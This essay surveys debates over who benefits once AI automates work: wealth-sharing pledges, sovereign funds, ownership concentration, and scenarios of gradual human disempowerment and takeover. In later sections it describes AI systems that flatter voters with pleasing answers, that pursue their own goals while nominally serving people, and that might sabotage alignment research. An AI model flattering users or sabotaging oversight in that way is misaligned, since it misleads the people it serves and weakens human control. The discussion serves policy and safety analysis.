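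Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, reported in October that Anthropic had also pledged 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, notes that stockholders must still approve this, and that the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. He cites reports of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The 5% would be worth between $75 billion and $100 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $280 to $370 for each American adult. Diamandis calculates that this pledge and a gift from Musk to American children together equal about two days of the country's pay.

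### Public ownership of the machines

Socialists have a more direct answer to who should own the machines. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the American government take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion. In *Norway Should Buy OpenAI*, Zachary Jones (2026) wants Norway's state investment fund to do the buying. He argues that AI models derive from the writing, images and code of all humanity, and that public money paid for much of the early research. On this argument, a public stake would return to people something they helped make.

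At today's valuations, even Sanders's plan would replace only a small part of most people's wages. If the $7 trillion stake paid out 5% a year, each American adult would get about $1,300. The stake would have to be worth about 35 times as much to pay today's median income. That might happen under full automation, but only if AI companies captured a large part of the gains, rather than chip and robot makers or landowners.

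In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds, such as oil in Norway and Alaska. Much of an AI company's value could leave with its researchers, while oil stays in the ground whoever owns it. The objection would be weaker once machines did the research.

Sanders's and Jones's proposals would both keep prices and markets, with the state as a large shareholder. Aaron Bastani's 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* goes further. Bastani expects automation and solar power to make labour and energy extremely cheap, and wants the state to provide housing, transport, education and health care free to everyone, so that people no longer depend on markets for these necessities.

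Trammell and Ho compare such schemes by how much control each gives people over the machines. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it can influence what companies do and still collect dividends if they move abroad. If people own the shares themselves, they get shareholder votes and dividends without going through the state. Their most extreme option is to fit machines with a switch that lets the citizens who own them shut them down, much as workers can now go on strike. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly.

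People could also buy shares with their basic income, but Trammell and Ho give two reasons the state might do it for them. Many people would save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could always go back to work. Widely spread ownership could also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich people who control fleets of drones.

### What the optimists take for granted

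All these futures depend on AI that does what people want. Barnett and colleagues compare the machines to an army of tireless servants but give no reason to expect them to obey. Musk also assumes obedience when he promises a castle for everyone. Amodei, by contrast, wants outside testers to check powerful models for the risk that people lose control of them, and he wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous ones. OpenAI's policy paper also warns of loss of control.

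People also need their claims to income to be enforced, because a share certificate or a pension is worthless otherwise. *Life after work* takes the safety of property for granted, whereas Altman treats the question of power as open. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes widespread flourishing but warns that it "is not guaranteed". By August he was worrying in public that too few people might end up in control of AI, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026).

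*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most of them describe a good outcome but skip the dangerous transition, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will hold power. It also argues that AI company leaders mostly talk about curing cancer and solving energy, which leaves open how to get through the transition and who will hold power.

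Barnett and colleagues argue that governments would choose to share the wealth. They say that rich people have only a modest influence on politics, and would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. This is a reason to think states would want to tax the owners of machines, but it doesn't show that they could collect the money. Amodei suggests which taxes could pay for income support and expects fast growth to create the tax base. Trammell and Ho deliberately set aside how states would raise the money.

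Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that once AI displaces human labour, governments could raise much of their revenue by taxing what people consume. That would no longer be enough if AI systems came to produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves, because human consumption would then be a small part of the economy. Governments would have to tax the AI systems directly, and taxing them more now would leave less to tax later, just as cutting more trees this year leaves fewer to grow. In a simple version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4% a year. The state would still need enough power over the AI systems to collect the tax.

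## The view that a few owners will hold almost all the wealth

The abundance view depends on governments sharing what the machines produce. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel conclude that if governments did little sharing, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Within that group, those who saved the most and invested for the longest term would own a growing share.

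Trammell and Patel think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality grows from generation to generation unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Rich people save a larger share of their income and get better returns on their savings. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to their access to better managers and more kinds of investment.

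### How accumulation used to correct itself

The workshop example illustrates a good reply from Piketty's critics. As long as only people can do the finishing, going from 100 robots to 900 cuts the robot owners' total income from 25 to 9. Anyone who adds a robot still gains a little, but the other owners together lose more.

If the robots can also do the finishing, the same increase raises the owners' income from 25 to 225, so the owners can keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns.

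Unequal ownership of something affects incomes only if that thing earns a lot of money. Trammell and Patel note that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, and that this hardly affects inequality. In rich countries, the share of income going to owners of capital has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Most of the rest has gone to workers as wages, which has limited how much concentrated ownership matters.

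Albrecht finds it plausible that AI would raise capital's share of income, but doubts that it would get close to 100%. He argues that the share would get that high only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital grew without limit. Perfect substitution doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. Even when robots can do both jobs in the workshop, the workers' share falls only as the number of robots rises.

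Much therefore depends on whether people would keep adding machines. A new machine has to earn enough to make up for the value it loses each year and to reward savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mostly through obsolescence, and that savers might want another 3%. Machines would then have to keep earning 33% of their value a year, no matter how many there already were. If returns fell below that, people would stop adding machines, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

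This condition is demanding, but obsolescence may make it look harder to meet than it is. Machines become obsolete because the same money buys better ones, so each dollar of savings also buys more capacity than before.

Even a capital share of 80% would allow extreme inequality. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households. If they also owned 54% of all capital, they would get 43% of national income before earning any wages. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell similarly says of his own prediction that a labour share that settled below 5% would have much the same consequences as one of zero, as would a higher share that went mostly to a few star entertainers.

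### What people own now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the American coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

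But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Company shares would probably gain the most from automation, and they are distributed far more unequally than wealth in general. The poorer half of American households own 1% of public shares, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for public shares at well over 0.9.

Poorer families with any wealth tend to have much of it in a home. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorest half of Americans own. Trammell and Patel think few assets would benefit less from automation than a cheap house, because it isn't useful for making robots or generating electricity, and the very rich wouldn't want it as a luxury.

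The land under the house might become valuable if solar farms and robot factories spread everywhere. However, most of a home's price today comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which would be worth less if nobody had to live near a job. Land without either is cheap enough that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

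Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality after full automation could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth. But they expect the rich to save more and earn better returns, which would keep inequality growing.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose a family owns 1% of all wealth, and its fortune grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 15%. After $t$ years, the family's share of all wealth is

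$$\frac{0.01 \times 1.20^t}{0.01 \times 1.20^t + 0.99 \times 1.15^t}$$

which comes to about 42% after a century. The family wouldn't need any special skill as investors. If all capital earned 25% a year, it would only have to reinvest 80% of its returns while everyone else reinvested 60%. The table shows its share of wealth on these assumptions, and also its share of all spending.

| Years | Family's share of wealth | Family's share of spending |
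|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 4% |
| 100 | 42% | 26% |
| 150 | 86% | 75% |
| 200 | 98% | 96% |

How concentrated wealth becomes depends heavily on how long the leading owners keep their lead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households earn persistently better returns than others, and these differences are the main cause of inequality. Even without redistribution, the model's Gini coefficient for wealth levels off at about 0.63, which is lower than in the United States today.

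One reason is that good returns fade. Wossnig uses studies of real households to set how quickly they fade, and at that rate a lead in returns halves about every eight years. If the family's lead in the example faded that quickly, the family would end up with less than 2% of all wealth instead of 98%.

People in Wossnig's model also buy shares with their wages, and when they die, people with little wealth take their place. Both keep wealth from becoming concentrated among a few people. Under full automation, most people might have no wages to invest, and the rich might live much longer or leave their money in trusts that their heirs can't empty. So the model doesn't refute Trammell and Patel, but it suggests a temporary advantage wouldn't be enough for a few owners to end up with almost all the wealth.

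### Why the lead might last

Trammell and Patel think access to private companies could give the rich a lasting advantage. New firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large private investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

The increase is likely because more of a company's value now lies in its technology. An outsider can count a company's lorries, but it's much harder to judge a secret algorithm, and publishing the details could destroy the algorithm's value. Large investors can pay experts to examine it privately, while small investors have to guess, so they offer less for the shares. Companies would have even less reason to go public if most people had hardly any money to invest.

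Many founders now become rich without starting with much capital. Trammell and Patel expect this source of new fortunes to disappear once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. The profits from a new company would then go to the owners of the AI that thought of it.

Trammell has since become less worried about private firms. In Patel's June 2026 podcast, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he said that privately held companies account for well under 20% of the total value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long, and thought AI might make it cheaper for other companies to do so. He guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy.

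Patel used the same point to explain why the Rockefellers don't already own everything. Index funds, which let an investor buy a small part of every large listed company, didn't exist in the early 20th century. A few companies later created most of the new value, and the fortunes of families that hadn't invested in them could stagnate. An heir can now keep up with the economy much more easily. But small savers can buy index funds too, so the funds may limit the advantage of the rich as much as they preserve it.

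The AI companies' own share of the gains is also uncertain. Imas compared electricity, where most of the benefits went to users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. If freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones, AI might be more like electricity, and owning a little of every company would be enough to share in the gains.

Even if everyone had access to the same investments, attitudes to risk would affect who ended up rich. Suppose an investment has an even chance each year of tripling your stake or losing all of it. Someone who stakes everything every year will almost certainly go bust, and someone who never invests won't grow richer. The Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, recommends staking a quarter of your wealth each year, which typically produces growth of about 6% a year. Trammell and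 Patel argue that, if people save equally and face the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule will eventually own nearly everything.

### Inheritance in place of work

Most people today begin adult life with little capital and save from their wages. When they retire, they live on their savings, and the machines and buildings they paid for raise the next generation's wages. Full automation would break this cycle, because young people would have no valuable work from which to earn savings, and older people's capital would no longer raise young people's pay.

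Children's wealth would then depend almost entirely on how much their parents had per child and what share of it they passed on. Education and talent would make little difference to income. If parents kept their wealth until they died, people might be many times richer in their last decades than earlier in life, especially if lifespans were much longer than today.

Bad decisions would also be much harder to undo. Today, a family that squanders its fortune can send its children out to work. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, the family and its heirs could probably never recover. They therefore expect rich families to use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending the money quickly.

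Charitable foundations might grow for the same reason. American foundations usually have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which today can use up much of their return. If investments earned 25%, a foundation could meet the requirement and still grow by roughly 20% a year, as fast as the family's wealth in the example.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts there would be many inheritances, because he expects AI this capable to cure ageing. Fewer inheritances might make wealth even more concentrated, because death currently divides fortunes between heirs and gives governments a chance to tax them.

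### Poor countries would stop catching up

The same reasoning applies to countries. Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who could produce far more with modern equipment, so importing machines and know-how raised output quickly. If machines could run without workers, a large workforce would no longer give these countries an advantage.

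Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy over the past half century. They expect the new technologies to reduce the need for both labour and natural resources, which would hurt countries that export either. Markets where the winner takes nearly everything would also favour rich countries.

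In the simplest case, capital earns the same return everywhere and every country reinvests the same share of that return. Suppose one country starts with $200,000 of capital per person and another with $10,000. Both could become far richer, but the first would stay 20 times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel expect the world to work roughly this way after full automation.

Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, so owning all of them would not give the poorest countries much more than that share for a long time. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

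Some rich countries could fall behind too. Wossnig simulates a country such as Britain that uses AI owned by American or Chinese companies. It pays them licence fees worth about an eighth of its output, and the foreign owners use their savings to buy its capital, eventually owning about 70% of it. If the fees grow as a share of output as automation spreads, foreigners end up owning nearly all of the country's capital. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how a country could use robots widely and still lose most of the income from them.

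A country could try to avoid this by buying foreign capital early. On Patel's podcast, Trammell suggested that poorer countries start now, either through state investment funds or by helping citizens buy shares. Returns would probably be high if machines became productive enough to replace most workers, so even modest savings might eventually pay for a lot. Trammell also favoured some retraining in case full automation takes a long time.

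Imas was somewhat more hopeful about growth at home. He gave the example of mobile banking, which is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians could skip an older stage of banking. Free AI models might allow similar leaps. But Nigeria would still need capital to run the models and build the robots, and would have to pay for it out of a much smaller income.

### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

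In the family example, everyone else's wealth also grows more than a million-fold over the century. Growth of 15% a year probably couldn't last that long, but even a small fraction of that increase would make people far richer than anyone is today. It isn't obvious that they should mind if someone else had much more.

Zvi thinks vast inequality would be acceptable as long as everyone was rich and safe. He says he would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now, and for him and his loved ones never to age or die, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and, by Zvi's account, would object to such inequality even if ordinary people could have $10 million a year.

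Zvi also cites a metastudy in *Nature* that found no link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. But any such study has to rely on societies where most people can still earn a living, so it is weak evidence about a world where nearly all income comes from capital and a few people own almost all of that capital.

The million-fold growth would also do nothing for people who start with no wealth, since they would have nothing to grow at 15% a year. Zvi accepts that they would die without help, and agrees with the optimists that a very small tax could support them. His view that inequality is tolerable therefore depends on some redistribution, though far less than equality would require.

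Some economists think the argument focuses on the wrong kind of inequality. Tom Holden, a critic of the essay, argued that we should care about what people consume, not how much wealth they have. An owner who reinvests almost everything doesn't eat better or live in a bigger house as their wealth grows. In the table, the family has 42% of the wealth after a century but accounts for only 26% of the spending.

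This difference would shrink over time. After 200 years, the family would do 96% of the spending even though it still saved more of its income than anyone else. The family could then outbid everyone else for every beautiful beach, even people a million times richer than they are today.

Wealth also gives people power even if they never spend it on themselves. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing consumption could equalise living standards, but argue that only spreading the ownership of capital would spread the power it brings. Governments might struggle to spread ownership, because owners could move their capital abroad. Zvi considers the link between wealth and power the best argument against extreme inequality. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he can no longer say that technology billionaires don't turn their money into political power.

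All of this assumes that humans would still own the machines. Zvi lists this among several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Others include that people could still make sensible investment decisions and that the law would protect property of any size. He writes that if all these assumptions held, their conclusion would follow from basic mathematics.

But the same mathematics would work against human owners if AI systems could own property. An AI doesn't need food or holidays, so it could reinvest nearly everything it earned, and it might well invest better than any person. In the table, an AI could take the place of the family, and all humans, including the richest, would then fall under "everyone else".

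## The view that people will lose power without any AI revolt

Trammell and Patel ask who would own the machines. Two other arguments, both from 2025 and neither involving an AI revolt, are about whether property, votes and rights would still give people power once nobody needed their work.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies would stop investing in ordinary people. AI would obey its owners, who would do very well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state. Company owners and presidents would lose theirs too, but later than everyone else. You can accept the first argument and reject the second, as one of the main critics roughly does.

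### Why states and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine argue that governments build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property pay more tax, and that technology companies offer free meals and stock options because they would otherwise lose good engineers. If AI did the work, this spending would bring little return. They call the result the intelligence curse, by analogy with rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil and so can neglect their people.

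Drago and Laine expect the change to start in large office-based firms. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. At first, most firms would just stop hiring juniors. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them a reason for layoffs, and better systems would replace managers and finally executives. In the last stage, some boards would find that their company did best with no employees. Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step and think people might keep an edge in long-term planning, though full automation would remove that edge too.

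Even a strong preference for human services might not help. Most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children, but somebody has to fund the school, and a state that gained nothing from educated adults would have less reason to pay. Firms wouldn't necessarily suffer if ordinary customers ran out of money. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker, which could sell robots to an army or to a billionaire who wants to settle Mars.

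Laine also worries about ambition, the subject of another chapter in the series. Talent has been surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded Blue Origin, yet SpaceX started two years later with much less money and has far outdone it. But anyone with enough chips could copy the best AI engineer, and Laine, like Trammell and Patel, expects people to lose the chance to get rich by founding companies. Laine thinks this would be a loss even if everyone had a comfortable income, because control of society would never change hands again.

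A state that kept investing in its people might fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine give the example of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and power spread to more people. An army of machines might concentrate power again, since it would need hardly any soldiers.

All this gives rulers less reason to look after people, but it doesn't prove they would stop. Voters could still demand pensions, and habits and laws can last a long time. Drago and Laine accept this, but expect rulers to follow their incentives in the long run. They don't think abundance would end the pressure to compete, because rivalry between countries has grown even as the world has become richer. A single country or company could end the competition by defeating everyone else, but then nobody could correct it if it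 became corrupt. AI might also help countries cooperate, though Drago and Laine expect it to replace workers first.

They want to protect the world against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, so that governments have less reason to put all AI under central control. They also want stronger democracies and AI that makes individuals more productive, followed later by AI that acts on each person's behalf. AI that helps people do their jobs could delay full automation, but it couldn't keep them economically useful afterwards.

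### How humanity as a whole could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues think today's economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need people to function. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI could remove it, and people would then find deliberate steering much harder.

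Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers have money because they work. If machines do all the work, people no longer earn wages to spend. They also can't pressure employers by striking, and boycotts matter less as consumers' share of spending shrinks.

AI would also take over decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest, because a firm that waited for a person to approve each decision would be slower than its competitors. Employers must pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for human workers, but face few such rules for AI. Students have less reason to train for work that AI might soon do, so firms could run short of skilled people and automate faster.

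Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them or after a healthier society outcompeted theirs. This crude limit didn't prevent genocide, but it stopped the worst ideas from lasting indefinitely. If AI systems write most of what people read and also pass ideas to one another, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed every person who believed it.

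AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one long before people learned to recognise the trick. Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early and mostly harmless example of culture spreading through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

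Governments depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, but AI police might not, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before the crowd formed. Laws might become so long and complicated that nobody could understand them without AI. Elections could continue, but politicians would depend on AI to explain the law and how to change it.

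If people use one of these systems to repair another, they may lose power over the first. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, as the abundance view expects. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they would give it more control over what they read. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The links between these systems could work in people's favour too. Voters who still had power could use it to protect their incomes, so it matters a lot how early they act.

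### A firm, a government and its voters

Suppose a food company lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices. The managers check every decision at first, but they are usually wrong when they overrule the AI, and a competitor that has stopped checking undercuts them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes what could happen next. The board tries to change direction against the AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. After this happens a few times, the board approves whatever the AI recommends.

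The government now gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits. Data centres have driven up the price of energy, which makes fertiliser and food more expensive. A minister considers limiting the data centres' energy use. The minister's AI adviser correctly predicts that the data centres would move to a neighbouring country and that revenue would fall, so the minister drops the idea.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects institutions to remove the minister from such decisions altogether. Careful human thought is slow, so an institution that compares it with AI will treat it as an expensive bottleneck, even if nobody wants to exclude people. Sahoo links this to policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible but minor problems while neglecting serious, less visible ones.

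Voters ask their AI assistants why food costs so much. The companies that make the assistants compete for users, who prefer answers that suit what they already believe, so some voters hear that prices will soon fall and others that the party they dislike is to blame. Few of them demand limits on data centres, so the next minister has even less reason to propose any. Each AI has done what its user or owner wanted, and people have lost some of their food supply without anyone deciding that they should.

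Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how this could happen to individuals. They searched real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases where relying on AI could distort people's view of reality or lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own. They don't count all deference as disempowerment. Someone who follows good tax advice may have lost nothing important. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises the study as finding that the potential for disempowerment appears to be growing.

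Sharma and colleagues link this to the larger scenario by suggesting that teams of people and AI might produce work that no longer reflected what the people valued, but still outcompete people working alone. The conversations can't show whether this would happen across a whole economy.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. It compares what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser with what they can expect to achieve after relying on one:

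$$\text{disempowerment} = V_{\text{alone}} - E[V_{\text{advised}}]$$

Both values measure success by the goals the person had at the start. If a voter could have got 60% of what they wanted alone, and now expects to get 45%, the loss is 15 points. If a good adviser got them 90%, the loss would be −30 points. But in the model, the longer the relationship continues, the less the person can secure without advice, even if their goals never change, so they would be in trouble if the adviser later became less helpful.

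### How powerlessness could end in death

An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and it can happen without anyone dying. Kulveit and colleagues say this scenario would qualify because people would lose the means to reverse it. They couldn't threaten to strike or revolt, and they might not understand the economy well enough to know what to change.

Relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control an ever smaller part of the world, is milder than absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people's spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while all other spending, such as on chips and power stations for AI, grows by 10% a year. If the price of energy rises by 5% a year and people always spend the same share of their budget on it, the amount of energy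 they can buy falls by about 2% a year.

| Years | People's total spending | Their share of the economy | Energy they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 25 | 2.1 times as much | 31% | 62% |
| 50 | 4.4 times as much | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 19 times as much | 0.3% | 15% |

After 50 years, people are doing very well by most measures, but they can afford less than half as much energy as before. If the same happened with land, food could become unaffordable even though the economy was richer than ever, and markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people needed. Entertainment might stay cheap, so people could go hungry while still having access to endless virtual worlds.

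It's a big step from there to everyone dying. The richest people could still outbid machines for a little farmland unless the price of necessities outgrew even their incomes or their property rights failed. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch thought the last people would most likely die in the 2040s, from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war. This is his personal estimate, and the argument about incentives doesn't by itself support such a precise date.

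In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi says he thinks humans will lose power by default, even if AI does what its users ask. He argues that people who hand more over to AI, often by giving it open-ended goals such as making the most money, will outcompete those who don't. He expects that humans would die out soon after losing power.

### Whether owners and rulers would lose power too

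Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. If people own all the machines, they receive all the income, even if none of it is wages, and their AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, they could multiply until competition drove those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also choose which culture to pay for.

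So Davidson expects a few people to become extremely powerful, much as Drago and Laine fear. He guesses that if AI does what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

But people can keep formal control long after they lose real control. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say over taxes or how the government spends them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landowners, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. AI could also change what owners want and spend their money on, if it produced most of the culture around them.

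The British monarchy is a less helpful example than it seems. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power, so the history is more like a violent takeover followed by a surrender than a slow drift.

Whether people stay in charge of a government depends largely on whom its AI obeys. If the AI serves the institution, with its rules and budgets, a president might have little to do except sign documents. If it serves the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship, which would be a disaster for most people but would leave at least one person in charge. A president who noticed they were losing power would have a strong reason to change the AI's instructions, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about why that would fail.

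### Whether obedient AI could warn and represent people

Davidson also points out that leaders would have truthful and extremely capable AI assistants that would tell them, if asked, whether a policy would eventually cause them to lose power. Ordinary people could have AI that represented their political interests, a remedy that Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest. Letting such AI make decisions might give people more control over their lives, as hiring a good lawyer does. Davidson compares insisting on human decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

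Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. Companies might not sell truthful AI, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers could make the companies look bad. Governments might want AI that justified what they were already doing. A few people would still seek out honest AI, but others would treat their warnings as political attacks. Davidson finds this case more convincing than he expected. He still doesn't rate the danger very highly, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other questions. Employees of AI companies would also want the truth for themselves.

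Even a truthful warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. If an AI told citizens that the government no longer needed them, they still could not put pressure on the government by threatening to strike.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post argues that corrigibility would solve gradual disempowerment, but the same problem limits this proposal. Corrigible AI, in the usual sense, lets people correct it or shut it down. That is valuable because it would let people reverse course. But a company that shut down its AI would still lose business to one that didn't, unless both agreed to shut theirs down.

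### Whether people would stop in time

In both arguments, markets and rivalry between states continue, as they do in most of the hopeful views, but here competition causes the harm. Even if everyone would rather keep control, people give it up because anyone who keeps it loses to someone who doesn't.

Davidson thinks the people at the top could escape this trap. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Each might gain by handing more control to AI whatever the others did, but all would lose if everyone did it. Because they would face this choice year after year, each could hold back on condition that the others did too. AI could help them negotiate. Unlike a sudden coup, a slow loss of power would also give them time to see what was happening.

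It may be harder than that, because hundreds of officials, executives and shareholders would have a say. A country would want to inspect its rival's AI before trusting it to keep an agreement, but the rival might refuse to show its code and training data to a foreign AI. Even willing parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a century and let AI take over afterwards. Davidson's own best case includes leaders with little selfish reason to object, because they would live well while AI wasted the rest of the universe's resources.

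In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out too much conflict. He says all the feedback in their scenario makes things worse, whereas real societies also push back. People who expect AI to take their power might organise against it well before it could do so. He calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a social singularity, and thinks the biggest disruptions may come both from advanced AI and from people's reactions to its expected arrival.

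Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and argue that people would have less leverage and face better surveillance. That reply is strongest late in the process. In the early years, companies and armies would still need people, so Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, though it's less clear that a revolt would end well.

### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

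Davidson believes the distinctive version of the argument requires AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't quite serve people either. If AI tried to seize power, the result would be an ordinary AI takeover, and he thinks people would keep control if AI reliably served their interests. For example, people might have to use an AI to stay competitive even though it gave them less than 1% of the value it created and spent the rest on its own goals.

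Davidson doubts that this state would last long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could work for years on making AI serve people better. They would probably succeed unless they were sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar risk of AI takeover. He concedes that the problem might be very hard, or that fewer and fewer people might care about solving it.

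Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The food company's AI is aligned in the sense that it does what its owners want, and people lose influence anyway. If an aligned AI has to serve humanity as a whole, the argument does depend on AI being misaligned. But AI could fall far short of that standard while obeying every company and government that used it.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require it to become extremely powerful. He thinks the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is speculative. Full automation would supply part of what that case lacks, since AI would by definition do all the work, but it wouldn't determine whether AI also made the decisive choices.

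80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely these scenarios are. It says some of them could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI runs for them, and people might knowingly choose that. The worry is that people would hand over control without meaning to and end up with something few of them would have chosen.

### What could be done

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of property and tax AI revenue to support human work.

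Timing could matter as much as the policy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Davidson suggests giving everyone some money from AI taxes, requiring them by law to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the state's generosity every year, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

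Most of these measures would cost money, and the more a rule cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it. Countries would also be tempted to avoid these measures, and if only some adopted them, the countries where people had the least power could end up with the strongest economies.

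## The view that humanity will die out or be replaced

AI that could do all the work could also keep running without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, calls such AI self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes AI systems that run their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair themselves, keep the power stations going and continue to expand.

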